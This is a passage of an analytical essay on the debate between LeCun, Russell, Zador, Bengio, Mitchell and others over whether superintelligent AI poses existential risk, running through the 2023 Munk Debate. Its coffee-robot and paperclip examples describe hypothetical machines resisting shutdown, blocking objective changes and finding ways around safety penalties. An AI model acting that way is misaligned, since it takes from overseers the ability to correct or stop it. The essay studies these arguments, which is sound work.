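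LeCun does not need all of these to be true without exception. Engineers can make up for poor foresight by correcting mistakes quickly, and he explicitly allowed for bad behaviour that nobody had predicted. To refute him, an opponent must therefore show that competent engineers can choose a bad objective and that they cannot correct it soon enough.

### What one safeguard would do

If the designers of the coffee robot add a safeguard term that subtracts 0.1 for disabling the human, doing so is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. This is less than the 0.95 for leaving the human alone, so the robot leaves the human alone. LeCun meant this kind of term when he wrote that the behaviour Russell feared was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and replied, "Yes, but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

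More generally, the robot disables the human only if

p × V > c

where *p* is the chance that the human would otherwise switch it off, *V* is the value of finishing the job and *c* is the penalty. A designer can make *c* as large as he likes, and he had better leave a wide margin. If people grow suspicious of the robot and the chance that they reach for the switch rises to 0.2, leaving them alone is worth only 0.8, and the penalty of 0.1 no longer deters it.

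But a large penalty deters the robot only from the act it covers. Suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door between the human and the switch, and nobody thought to penalise that. Locking the door is worth 1, so the robot locks it. This hurts nobody, but it prevents the human from turning the robot off. If the designers add a penalty for locking doors, the robot may find another way to block the switch. They could instead penalise anything that stops people from turning it off. That would cover every case, but the robot would need a reliable way to recognise such things, and the safeguard would no longer be a simple term.

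LeCun is right that a robot with a single errand stops caring about its survival once it has delivered the coffee. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) treated the example as essentially the same as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, but the paperclip machine never finishes its job. Most useful machines would fall somewhere between the two. Suppose the robot has to bring one cup every morning for a hundred mornings, and each morning there is a 5% chance that somebody switches it off for good before it delivers the cup. If it leaves people alone, it can expect to deliver 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 19 cups. If it blocks the switch on the first morning, it can expect to deliver 100, so a penalty worth ten cups for blocking the switch would not stop it.

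The longer job also bears on LeCun's claim that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he asked, why don't non-social animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? The claim is right for the single errand, where staying switched on is worth 0.05 to the robot and the coffee is worth 1. But over a hundred mornings, staying switched on is worth about 81 cups out of 100. The strength of the subgoal depends on how much the machine would lose by being switched off. A solitary animal has little to gain from dominating its neighbours, so its failure to try is weak evidence about a machine with much to gain.

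Russell showed that a fixed objective can give a machine an incentive to resist control, and the locked-door example suggests that forbidding particular kinds of resistance leaves that incentive in place. LeCun can reply that the incentive has a definite strength and that a designer who anticipates it can outweigh it. We can't use such calculations to predict how many ways around a safeguard a real machine would find, or whether its designers would have thought of them first.

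### Would killing people be the best plan?

Zador argued that killing everyone would almost never be the robot's best plan. If the robot is not omnipotent, he said, killing people is dangerous for it because they will retaliate, and they might also build protector robots whose sole concern is to stop other robots from killing people. If the robot is omnipotent, it has many other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

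The coffee example can include the risk of retaliation. If attacking the human brings a 0.2 chance that other people destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, the attack is worth 0.8, and the robot is better off risking being switched off. Zador was right that Russell's toy robot kills so readily because Russell gave it a button that carries no risk. Russell answered that he had only described the optimal solution to the problem as he had defined it. He compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. Zador wrote that someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, but that this would not be a natural or likely answer. He argued that human beings think of killing first only because they so often resort to it themselves.

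But in Zador's own alternative, the robot has a force field around its off switch, so nobody can turn it off. Russell replied that this was also one of the things researchers were trying to avoid. Zador's argument makes deliberate extermination less likely but not loss of control, because even if murder is only one of a thousand ways a robot could protect itself, the others still leave it beyond human control.

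### Why would we build machines like that?

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build a machine that could fetch coffee and kill people, without also giving it guidelines from which it could understand that coffee is not worth a human life. She agreed with LeCun that leaving these out would be odd, but said that aligning a machine with human values was "not easy" and remained a research problem, though she was more optimistic about it than Russell. Zador later agreed that the problem was important and unsolved.

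LeCun wrote that designing good objectives is hard. This is consistent with his talk of simple terms if he meant that it is hard to make a machine behave well in every respect but easy to keep it from being catastrophic. On that reading, engineers may disagree about the finer points of a machine's behavior, but they will all include basic safeguards. That position is reasonable, but the locked door is the sort of case that counts against it, because the designers included a safeguard and the robot got around it.

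Richard Mallah replied to Rossi that there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that there were strong economic pressures to make money from AI before it was safe enough. The economic pressures are a problem for the designer version even if every safeguard is simple, because a company may know exactly what to add and still sell the machine without it.

Russell answered her that this is "what we are doing, all the time", because engineers build machines on the standard model. He cited social media systems that maximise clicks, and a photo labeller that minimises its total number of errors and so treats an insulting mistake the same as a trivial one. He saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine, so he thought researchers would have to change the way they do AI.

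Bengio, who would debate against LeCun in Toronto four years later, then tried to sum up. As he saw it, LeCun and Zador thought people would be stupid not to program in laws to protect humans, while Russell feared that a gap would always remain between those laws and what people want. A powerful AI might exploit the gap, as powerful companies often act legally but immorally. The question, he wrote, was whether people could handle misalignment. He was not certain that they could, but thought it reasonable to expect that they would be able to in future. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem and Russell was not.

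Neither side had offered that figure, but it suggests a possibility the insults had obscured, which is that both sides may have thought a catastrophe very unlikely and still disagreed about whether to worry. A one in a thousand chance of losing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Russell told Pinker the following year that he did not find such a catastrophe particularly plausible, which fits this reading. But it can't fully explain the dispute, because LeCun expected ordinary engineering to deal with the problem and Russell thought it was the cause.

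### The click-through argument

After Russell named click-through as an example of a bad objective, LeCun cited Facebook's record in his defence. He wrote that engineers needed a way to change objectives quickly when problems came to light. By his account, Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He said it had also taken measures to limit clickbait and favoured material that friends shared.

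Russell replied that this "makes my point for me", arguing that Facebook must have stopped because it had the wrong objective. He wrote that the platform was not especially clever but was enormously powerful because billions of people spent hours a day on it, and competent engineers had still given it a bad objective. He concluded "QED", though he granted that Facebook had luckily managed to change the objective.

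LeCun called the Facebook story "unremarkable". He wrote that businesses and governments shape behaviour with incentives, penalties and rules, which sometimes have bad side effects because societies are complicated. People then correct those effects, he argued, as Facebook had.

Russell's example is very effective against the view that competent engineers never give an influential system a bad objective, but LeCun's claim was narrower. Russell represented him as saying that one would have to be "extremely stupid" to put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine. LeCun had written about an open-ended objective, without safeguards, in a machine that was both superintelligent and super-powerful. He had also said that competent designers would provide a way to change the objective, and by his own account Facebook had one. Neither man said how long the old objective had been in use or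 how much harm it had done, so readers can't judge whether the correction came in time.

The Facebook example does count against the comparison with brakes. Anyone can see before the first drive that a car needs brakes. Either Facebook's engineers did not foresee what maximising clicks would do, or somebody did and the company went ahead because clicks were profitable. The first possibility weakens the premise that competent engineers foresee such problems, and the second is an example of the economic pressure Mallah described.

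In the Future of Life Institute conversation of June 2020, Russell told Pinker a neater version of the exchange. In his telling, LeCun said there was "really no risk", and Russell brought up click-through. LeCun said Facebook had stopped using it years ago, Russell asked why, and LeCun answered, "Oh, because it was the incorrect objective." In the archived thread, Russell asked that question and answered it himself in the same comment. LeCun had not written that there was no risk, only that he disagreed that it was high. Ben Pace, who archived the thread, corrected some typing errors, and his copy could be missing a comment posted elsewhere. But on the surviving evidence, Russell attributed his own inference to LeCun. The inference is fair, since LeCun had described the change as a case of people correcting bad side effects. But the retelling omits LeCun's actual reply, and so omits the question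 of whether people can correct a bad objective in time.

### Correcting a machine in time

Towards the end of the thread LeCun suggested four points on which he and Russell might agree:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Because of this, it must be possible to update objectives.
- People must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children.

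He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a badly designed, "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective. This is a much better statement of his view than the one about moronic objectives. It no longer assumes that designers can foresee every problem, or that anybody who chooses a bad objective must be stupid. His argument now depends almost entirely on people being able to correct a bad objective.

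The coffee robot example suggests an explanation for the "somehow". Suppose the robot's owners decide they would rather have tea. If its only reward comes from coffee, a new objective is as bad as a shutdown, because either way the coffee never arrives. The robot therefore has the same reason to block the change as it had to block the switch. Facebook's engineers could replace their system's objective because the system had no plans for keeping it. Russell came close to saying this when he said that Facebook's pursuit of profit "means we cannot switch it off", but he never put the point to LeCun directly. LeCun never explained why a capable machine with a fixed objective would let people use the mechanism for changing it.

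LeCun did argue that machines would be easier to correct than people, because laws can influence a person only by threatening punishment, whereas engineers can alter a machine's objective directly. He had also relied on rules and laws in Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, when the interviewer asked about a hedge-fund program that buys up food and then destroys the rest of the world's supply to raise the price. He said there that learning to make AI reliable would take time, as it had taken time to build aeroplanes that don't crash. In the thread he recalled that early jetliners had lost wings and early cars had lacked seat belts. These are good examples of engineers learning from accidents, but none of those accidents came close to killing everyone who could learn from it. LeCun also conceded that society's methods of correcting companies and governments occasionally fail, and he called this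 a more immediate existential threat than AI.

Bengio raised the possibility of machines clever enough to foil human attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could then use equally powerful AI to set them, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, and a discriminator learns to tell them from the originals. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased. If researchers fix the discriminator and train the generator against it, the generator settles on a single kind of output unless something else forces it to vary. A learned safeguard can thus have the same weakness as a written one, because a system can learn to produce only what satisfies it. Bengio still liked LeCun's idea of training values into machines, and hoped it would handle surprises better than fixed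 rules.

LeCun also maintained that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody set up fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity, he wrote, yet they foresaw global warming five decades earlier and outwitted everyone else in a campaign to keep burning carbon. When he used the same example in 2020, Pinker gave a simpler explanation, that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. This does little to weaken Russell's argument, because damage that nobody pays for is what he means by something missing from the objective. If climate change doesn't threaten human existence, the example doesn't refute LeCun's claim, but it still shows that people can know for decades about a harm nobody designed and fail to stop it.

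Russell and LeCun were answering different questions through much of the thread. Russell asked what would happen if researchers kept to the standard model and machines became better at achieving their objectives. He concluded, without needing to know how such machines would work, that people should build something else. LeCun asked what engineers would actually build. He pointed out that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system to optimise an objective in advance, and it then carried out its task without referring to the objective again. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Both could be right, and LeCun's recommendation that people keep revising the objective already departs from the fixed objective that Russell was attacking.

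Bengio's last comment, which ends the archived thread, connected the two questions. As agents become more powerful, he wrote, they find it easier to exploit a misaligned objective and each mistake does more harm, which leaves little time or warning to react. LeCun later told the BBC, according to Mogg's *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*, that "if you realize it’s not safe you just don’t build it". A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a later discussion of similar claims, distinguished between claiming that there is no threat and claiming that people will see the threat and stop. The commenter thought the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get, and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop if it had not found a way to make its AI safe.

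## Does "intelligence" mean the same thing in both halves of the argument?

Russell accused Pinker of defining "intelligent" so that an intelligent machine always behaves well. Other critics accuse people who warn about superintelligence of using "intelligence" in two senses, a rich one to explain why the machine would be so powerful and a thin one to explain why it might kill everyone.

In the thin sense, intelligence is skill at reaching any given goal. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence and find it in Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in Russell's very similar one. In the rich sense, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence, it covers all human mental abilities, including common sense and the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide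 that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win, whereas a chess program just plays the best move.

Bostrom uses both senses. He states the orthogonality thesis in the thin sense, but he defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes people in practically every field. One version of that definition includes "general wisdom" among the fields. A machine wiser than any human that still turns the planet into paperclips does sound like a contradiction.

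### Common sense and the climate machine

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, took up that definition in an October 2019 New York Times article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019). She criticized an example of Russell's in which people tell a superintelligent climate system to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and it decides to reduce the human population to zero. She objected that this machine is supposed to have better social skills than any human and yet no common sense. She thought that Bostrom and Russell had imagined a mind with all the flexibility of a human that somehow kept the speed, precision and programmability of a computer.

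Mitchell thinks human intelligence is an integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that even our "irrational" biases may help make us generally intelligent. If so, nobody will be able to insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives will develop along with the rest of its mind as it learns from human society, and its common sense and values will temper how it pursues them. She wrote that she could not prove this.

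She borrowed an illustration from Douglas Hofstadter, who asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered, "perhaps not". Our neurons perform elaborate calculations, but we can't use them to add up a grocery bill. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a thinking machine could directly use its own circuits. It has no bearing on what the machine would want, and it is a much weaker reason to expect limits on what the machine could do, because the machine could use a calculator, as we do.

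In February 2021, Mitchell and Russell debated on the Munk Debates podcast whether the quest for true AI "is one of the great existential risks of our ..." (Munk Debates, *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, 2021). According to a listener's account, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied with the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of specifying a good objective in advance. A summary by the Computing Community Consortium reports that he compared people who give a machine a fixed objective to King Midas, whose wish turned his food and family to gold.

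Mitchell also said that superintelligence was a long way off, because seventy years of research had shown AI to be much harder than people thought. That is a reason for less urgency, but it isn't evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would have common sense.

The listener concluded that the two were not really disagreeing, because Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to steer the future towards a goal, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to friendly and helpful. I don't think the difference in definitions fully explains the dispute, because Mitchell also makes a claim about which machines are possible. She believes that nobody can build a machine with the power Russell describes unless it also acquires much of our common sense and values.

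One commenter on the listener's account granted that a capable machine could probably tell what people mean by their instructions. But Mitchell seemed to assume that the machine would also examine and correct the goals its training had given it. That assumption overlooks the difference between knowing what people want and wanting it, which Pinker's critics had also pointed out.

In *Existential risk from AI* (April 2021), Harris put a subtler version of Russell's argument to Mitchell. He suggested that the danger was a creative system finding a solution whose drawbacks nobody had foreseen, rather than making an obvious blunder like killing everyone to cut emissions. Mitchell had not seen that kind of subtlety in Russell, but she called it "a good counter-argument" and gave the example of Bitcoin. Brilliant people created it to decentralise currency, and they may not have foreseen how much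 mining it would damage the environment. With this example, Mitchell conceded more than she seemed to notice. Bitcoin's creators had grown up in human society and presumably had as much common sense as anyone, so common sense can't be enough to prevent such side effects.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Mitchell's objection depends on a theory of how minds develop. Müller and Cannon's objection is about logic and would stand even if her theory were wrong. They ask what "intelligence" would have to mean for both the premise about superintelligent AI escaping human control and the orthogonality thesis to be true.

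| Sense of "intelligence" | AI would escape control | Any goal is possible | Result, on their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| General in the control premise, instrumental in the goal premise | True | True | Invalid, because the sense changes |
| General in both | True | False | Unsound |
| Instrumental in both | Doubtful | True | Unsound |

Someone could defend the mixed reading by saying that general intelligence includes skill at reaching goals. One reply is that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part of the machine's intelligence.

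If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument, they think the orthogonality thesis fails. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the revised ones. Someone brought up to devote his life to counting grains of sand could reconsider that goal. A machine far more intelligent than us ought to be able to do the same.

If "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals in both halves of the argument, it is hard to see how the machine becomes dangerous. Existing programs play chess better than any human but have no information about the world beyond the board. In a well-known story by Omohundro, a chess computer works out that it would win more often if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon argue that the computer must think beyond chess to reach this conclusion, which is a mark of general intelligence. If it can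 do that, it is unclear why it would not also ask whether winning at chess is worth so much.

Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. Under the risk argument, it can think that robbing a bank and bribing its opponent would let it win, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently can't think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. They call the line between these two kinds of thought arbitrary.

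Their own comparisons suggest where the line might be. They liken instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways of carrying out his orders, and general intelligence to an army's general, who must keep redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general steps back further than the soldier, but she only gives up one means of winning the war for another, and she doesn't ask whether the war is worth winning. Similarly, the adult who lets the child win cares more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. Both examples show that a broad intelligence can drop a lesser goal for a more important one, but neither shows that it will give up the most important one.

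Müller and Cannon's "general intelligence" combines competence across many kinds of problem with a readiness to revise one's ultimate ends. A machine needs broad competence to escape human control, but nobody has shown that it also needs to be ready to revise its ultimate ends.

### Is skill at reaching goals enough?

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, gives the fullest reply. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that skill at reaching goals is the only kind of intelligence either premise needs. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, and thinks it sometimes would, but he expects it to change them rarely.

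A hypothetical machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible needs some standard for deciding whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. While it deliberates, its goal is still paperclips, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result. Usually this means keeping its goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the first one and destroy every paperclip it finds unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine agrees at once, because agreeing leads to more paperclips. It has reflected on its goal and abandoned it for purely instrumental reasons.

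He also answers the list of forbidden thoughts. He argues that a superintelligence could consider the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, but would not necessarily believe it. Intelligence helps us reject falsehoods as well as discover truths, so a more intelligent being is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, its utility is zero and the proposition is false.

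This refutes the claim that the line is arbitrary, at least for a machine with one clear and fixed final goal. Whether advanced machines would have such goals is less certain. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason would have shown that maximising paperclips was never really its goal. He admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in this, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible. He also suggests that people keep changing their aims because they are confused about what they want, and may not have final goals at all. A critic could reply that the only generally intelligent creatures we know have shifting and rather muddled goals, and that general intelligence may require such minds. That would be a version of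 Mitchell's view, and no definition of intelligence can rule it out.

Häggström accepts that the argument would fail if three disputed doctrines were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes Derek Parfit and Peter Singer as hoping that instrumental reason might lead to real moral insight, while Hume held that it is compatible with any end. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that reflection might lead machines towards one of several stable goals, in which case developers would have to start a machine off in the right place.

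Even a machine that discovered the moral truth might not spare us. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if pleasure were the only good, the machine would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be a poor use of the material. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it and add that it might not involve harming anyone. If they are right, a machine's ability to reflect on ethics does not guarantee human safety.

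### A chess engine, a sociopath and a corporation

A chess engine supports the orthogonality thesis because it plays superbly and has no goal beyond chess, if it has any goal at all. It does not support the rest of the risk argument, because it can act only on the board and is therefore harmless. Müller and Cannon are right that more of the same skill would not make it dangerous. It would need broader competence, including some understanding of people. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence already requires that breadth with the phrase "a wide range of environments", but it does not require wisdom about which goals to pursue.

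Harris asked Mitchell whether sociopaths, and Hitler in particular, showed that a person can be intelligent without having decent values. Mitchell answered that sociopaths have emotions and grow up among other people, so they are a poor analogy for a machine. She added that they can be fairly intelligent, function very well in society and do great damage. Her reply defends the claim that intelligence needs a social upbringing, but only by weakening the claim that such an upbringing produces good values. When Harris asked whether caring about others was the critical thing, she put more weight on understanding them and predicting what they will do, which a swindler can also do.

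The sociopath shows only that someone can be intelligent without having a conscience, since most people who grow up in society do acquire one. The example is also limited because his victims and the police are about as clever as he is.

The corporation is the strangest of the three examples, because the writer who used it first made the charge about machines. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's scenario of an AI that has the job of picking strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human yet be unable to step back and consider whether what it was doing was a good idea. He calls the ability to step back in this way "insight", and thinks it would be the best test of whether an AI had reached human-level cognition. Then he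 realised that we are already surrounded by machines without insight, which we call corporations. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

Chiang thought this explained the fear, because technology executives had imagined a superintelligence that behaved like their own companies. But the example also removes the oddity he started with, because it describes something powerful and full of intelligent people that pursues a narrow goal regardless of the damage. Alexander's reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), observed that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because its employees do, but has no incentive to act on the knowledge. Alexander thought it very odd to treat such a close resemblance as evidence against the danger. The existence of stars, for example,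 is no reason to think people will never build fusion power plants.

Some commenters on Alexander's reply thought he had missed the point, because Chiang's subject was the danger of capitalism. They are right about most of the essay, but towards the end Chiang writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that strawberry fields everywhere are not in its own or anyone else's best interests. A machine that wanted only strawberries would think those fields were in its interests. Chiang had also explained earlier that people with good judgement can work inside an organisation that ignores their judgement.

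A corporation is still weaker evidence than a single machine would be, because its employees can refuse orders or resign, and governments can regulate it. It shows that great ability can go with a narrow goal, but it is little evidence of whether people could control a machine with both.

### Is it a motte-and-bailey?

The argument can be restated with one sense of "intelligence" throughout:

1. People may build a machine that is much better than they are at reaching goals in almost any environment, including one in which they are trying to stop it. If so, they could not control it.
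2. That skill can go with almost any final goal.
3. So a machine beyond human control could have a goal whose pursuit would kill everyone.

There is no equivocation here, though both premises remain open to dispute. The conclusion is only that the disaster is possible. To establish a serious danger, someone must also show that the machines people actually build are reasonably likely to have such goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, helps to show how large a step this is. It distinguishes a strong thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in any environment, from a weak thesis, that almost any such combination is possible in at least one environment. The weak thesis could be true even if no dangerous combination could arise in the companies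 that build AI.

It isn't fair to accuse Russell of a motte-and-bailey, a retreat from a bold claim to a modest one under pressure. He uses "intelligent" in the instrumental sense throughout, and he openly gives his reason for moving from click-maximising programs to superintelligent ones, which is that both have fixed objectives, though one can reject that argument.

Bostrom is more open to the charge. He used "intelligence" in two senses, and "general wisdom" was a poor phrase for a machine that might want only paperclips. He also wrote that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating superintelligence, a much stronger claim than the orthogonality thesis. But using a word loosely is a lesser fault than a motte-and-bailey. Even *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, which makes the motte-and-bailey accusation, calls his original arguments a reasonable answer to anyone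 who thinks AI is guaranteed to behave morally. The accusation fits readers who treat that answer as proof that disaster is likely better than it fits Bostrom.

Häggström comes close to retreating at the end of his reply. He says the Moral Realism Tall Order might be false, so the risk is not zero and the argument's conclusion stands. This is a very modest claim. But he warns in a footnote that he does not mean a tiny probability, puts his own estimate for the next hundred years at about 10 per cent, and refers to a separate book for his reasons. He isn't retreating, because he states plainly which claim he has argued for and where to find the case for the other.

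The same complaint applies to the critics. Mitchell told Harris that she did not believe the orthogonality thesis "at all". After he pressed her on unforeseen side effects, she said that she objected more to the idea of superintelligence, and that she saw no near-term threat from it. She had retreated to a much more modest claim, though she did so openly and said more than once that she might be wrong.

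## Understanding human wishes without sharing them: the 2023 Munk Debate

Melanie Mitchell made her case again on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. She and Yann LeCun opposed the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also studies machine learning, supported it. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the event as sold out. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and then a short rebuttal, followed by about forty minutes of open discussion and closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, gave the debaters Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers more than extinction.

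The two opponents of the motion relied on different versions of the capability-asymmetry charge. Mitchell argued that a superintelligent machine would not misread what people wanted, and LeCun argued that engineers would not build an unsafe one.

### The interviews before the debate

Griffiths interviewed all four speakers before they went on stage. LeCun told him that making AI safe was an ordinary engineering problem, comparable to making turbojets safe. He said nobody had yet invented the kind of system that could reach human-level intelligence, so demanding a safe one now was "like asking for turbojets to be safe in 1930". He told both Griffiths and the BBC that people would not build such a system if they could not make it safe. He cited nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people took seriously in the 1950s and then abandoned as too dangerous.

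Those examples show that people sometimes give up a promising technology. But anyone can foresee what might happen in a nuclear car crash without building the car. LeCun's argument holds only if the danger of an AI system is equally plain to its builders before the system does serious damage.

LeCun also called systems like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe", and said they would still be unsafe if developers scaled them up to human-level intelligence, which he did not expect to happen. He bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. He said he was not worried because he had such a design in mind, but he admitted that he and his colleagues had not built it and did not know whether it would work. The designer version of the charge requires precautions that work, and LeCun could offer only an untested design.

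Tegmark's interview contains a good reply to the designer version. For years, he said, people had recommended against connecting powerful systems to the internet, teaching them to write code, or teaching them to manipulate people. Companies then did all three under commercial pressure. Richard Mallah had described this pressure in the 2019 thread, and Tegmark's account gives examples of it. LeCun could answer that the advice concerned machines far more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring it for a chatbot was not reckless. Even so, the example shows that companies can quickly abandon a precaution when it threatens their profits.

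In her interview, Mitchell said that current systems "have no agency of their own" and want nothing, and that the only plausible danger came from people using them to do harm. She did not mention misunderstood instructions.

Griffiths asked Bengio why an AI would want to hurt anyone. Bengio answered with instrumental convergence, saying that a system might need to control, please or fool people to survive. He added that it is very hard to ask a machine for what we really intend, and that the mismatch could lead to actions "that maybe the AI doesn't realize is really bad for us". This answer is open to Mitchell's objection, because a machine that can fool people ought to have a fair idea of what harms them. Later in the interview he gave an explanation that avoids the objection, since it describes a machine that could understand exactly what it was doing to us. Evolution gave humans guardrails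 as well as intellect, he said, and engineers may reproduce the intellect without the guardrails.

### Mitchell and the two kinds of common sense

Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* is a machine-made summary of the recording. It calls LeCun "John" and often fails to identify the speaker, so it is more reliable for the arguments than for exact wording. According to the summary, Mitchell's opening statement dismissed the idea of a malevolent superintelligence, then the idea of a well-meaning one that misinterprets its instructions. She called the second idea the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would have common sense and would understand the reasons behind a request. If people asked it to fix climate change, it would know that they wanted to avoid human extinction. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell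 on Munk Debates* records her using the same argument against Russell in 2021.

On stage she added that it would make no sense to give unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI that lacked these basic aspects of intelligence. This is the designer version of the argument, and she can still rely on it if the machine version fails. Her combined argument is that a machine with common sense will not kill everyone by mistake, and sensible people will not put a machine without it in charge. This covers every case only if "common sense" means the same thing in both parts.

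Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thinks "common sense" covers both facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and moral judgments, such as that it is bad to murder your friend and take his belongings. He argues that a mind can have the factual kind without the moral kind. His example, which Harris had also put to Mitchell, is the high-functioning sociopath, who knows what other people consider wrong but isn't moved by it.

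People who ask for a stable climate also want to stay alive. This is a fact about them, and a machine could learn it the same way it learns the sizes of animals. It could also learn that people condemn murder. Mitchell's argument makes it very plausible that a superintelligence would know all this, but not that it would act on it. A machine with only factual common sense would also pass many of the tests that sensible people might set before trusting it, so her fallback is weaker than it looks.

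Byrnes expects AI to have factual common sense without moral motivation unless researchers make a specific effort and find new technical ideas. This is a much stronger claim than saying AI could have one without the other, and whether it is true depends on how developers build and train AI systems.

### What Bengio and Tegmark answered

Karl von Wendt, who admitted to being heavily biased in favour of the motion, wrote a post-mortem of the debate, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023). One commenter on the post regretted that, when Mitchell said a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret our goals, her opponents did not reply that it would understand them and just not care.

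The commenter was right about that moment, as far as the summary shows. In his rebuttal, straight after Mitchell's opening, Tegmark asked for evidence that AI was not a threat, for probabilities, and for a plan to deal with malicious users. But the point did come up later in the debate. According to Video Highlight, an unnamed speaker said that intelligence is a tool and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. The same passage includes the claim that it is naive to assume a smarter AI would automatically care about humans. A garbled sentence about mammoths follows, and its original point was probably that human intelligence did them no good.

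So somebody arguing for the motion did say that intelligence doesn't bring concern for others. In the summary, nobody applies this to Mitchell's climate example, where it would have answered her directly. A listener could easily have taken it as a reply to LeCun's general optimism about intelligence and still believed that the risk argument depended on a machine misunderstanding its orders. Von Wendt similarly observed that nobody used the term "orthogonality thesis" on stage. He thought Bengio or Tegmark should have explained the idea at the start and returned to it whenever their opponents said a superintelligence would have no reason to do harm.

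They spent much of their time on dangers the charge doesn't apply to. Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out, in his interview and again on stage. The first was a system with a goal slightly different from ours, which might destroy us as a by-product, as people have destroyed other species. The second was a murderer with an obedient superintelligence. The third was competition. Companies replace their managers with AI because their rivals have done so, armies replace their generals, and people gradually lose control of their future without anyone deciding that they should.

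The competition story is a particular problem for the designer version because it doesn't require anyone to blunder. Each company may see where the process is leading and still decide that it has to take part. One of the opponents answered that it wasn't clear AI would make companies perform better, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. Those are reasons to doubt that the process would go so far, but they have nothing to do with anyone's intelligence.

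On malicious users, Mitchell said that terrorists could already find out how to make weapons online, and that the complexity of society hindered them. LeCun said that good people greatly outnumbered bad ones and would have more powerful AI. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark had given no credible mechanism by which AI could cause extinction. That complaint is reasonable about his opening statement, which relied heavily on the growing destructive power of technology in general.

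### LeCun, the mouse and the fire brigade
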